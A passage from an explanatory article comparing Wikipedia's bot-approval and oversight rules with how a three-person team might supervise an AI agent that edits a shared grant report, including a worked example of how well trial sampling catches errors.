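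In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly because people can't trust it enough, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. He thought agents could still help by alerting editors to news they might otherwise miss.

### Which rules suit a small team

Several of the rules for bots would work for the grant report with little change.

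| Wikipedia's rule | What the team could do |
|---|---|
| A bot has a named operator | Tomasz repairs whatever his agent damages |
| Permission covers a stated task | He tells the others that the agent will shorten only the results chapter |
| A bot starts with a trial | Ruth reads the first five changes before the agent continues |
| A page can exclude bots | Ines marks the budget chapter as closed to agents |
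| Other editors can stop many bots | Any of the three can stop any agent |

The exclusion would have saved Ines's sentence about unspent money if the shared editor had enforced it. On Wikipedia, bot operators have a reason to respect such markers because other editors can complain about their bots. A team using a commercial agent can't rely on the agent's developer to have considered such markers.

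A trial is less useful for a writing agent than for a bot. Tomasz's agent made two bad changes out of forty, or 5%. If a bot made mistakes at that rate, a trial of 50 edits would reveal at least one about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But if Ruth read five of the agent's forty changes at random, she would have a 24% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. A single mistake in a bot's trial also often reveals a fault that affects many pages, because a bot repeats one kind of edit, whereas an agent that shortens a chapter makes a different judgement in each sentence.

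Other parts of Wikipedia's system depend on having many people. The Bot Approvals Group can judge a request independently because most of its members have no stake in it, but in a team of three, the person who wants to use the agent is one of the three people deciding. The best substitute is probably to require approval from the chapter's author. That would have given Ruth a say before the agent started, but it would not help if she were running it herself.

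Wikipedia also relies on strangers to notice mistakes. Anyone can read a page's history, and the English edition has more than 800 administrators who can block a bot. Geiger and Halfaker found that Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every bot conflict they examined, though sometimes slowly. Mathbot and another bot, FrescoBot, changed the format of the same links back and forth for over two years before anyone raised it. Three colleagues can't count on an outsider to find an error, and in their editor, Ines can't open the history. Letting commenters read it would be an easy improvement.

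The team also has a deadline, which a Wikipedia article doesn't. If a bot damages an article, someone can repair it the next day, and later readers will see the corrected text. But once Tomasz has sent the report to the foundation, correcting the shared document won't change the foundation's copy, so the team has to find mistakes before he sends it.
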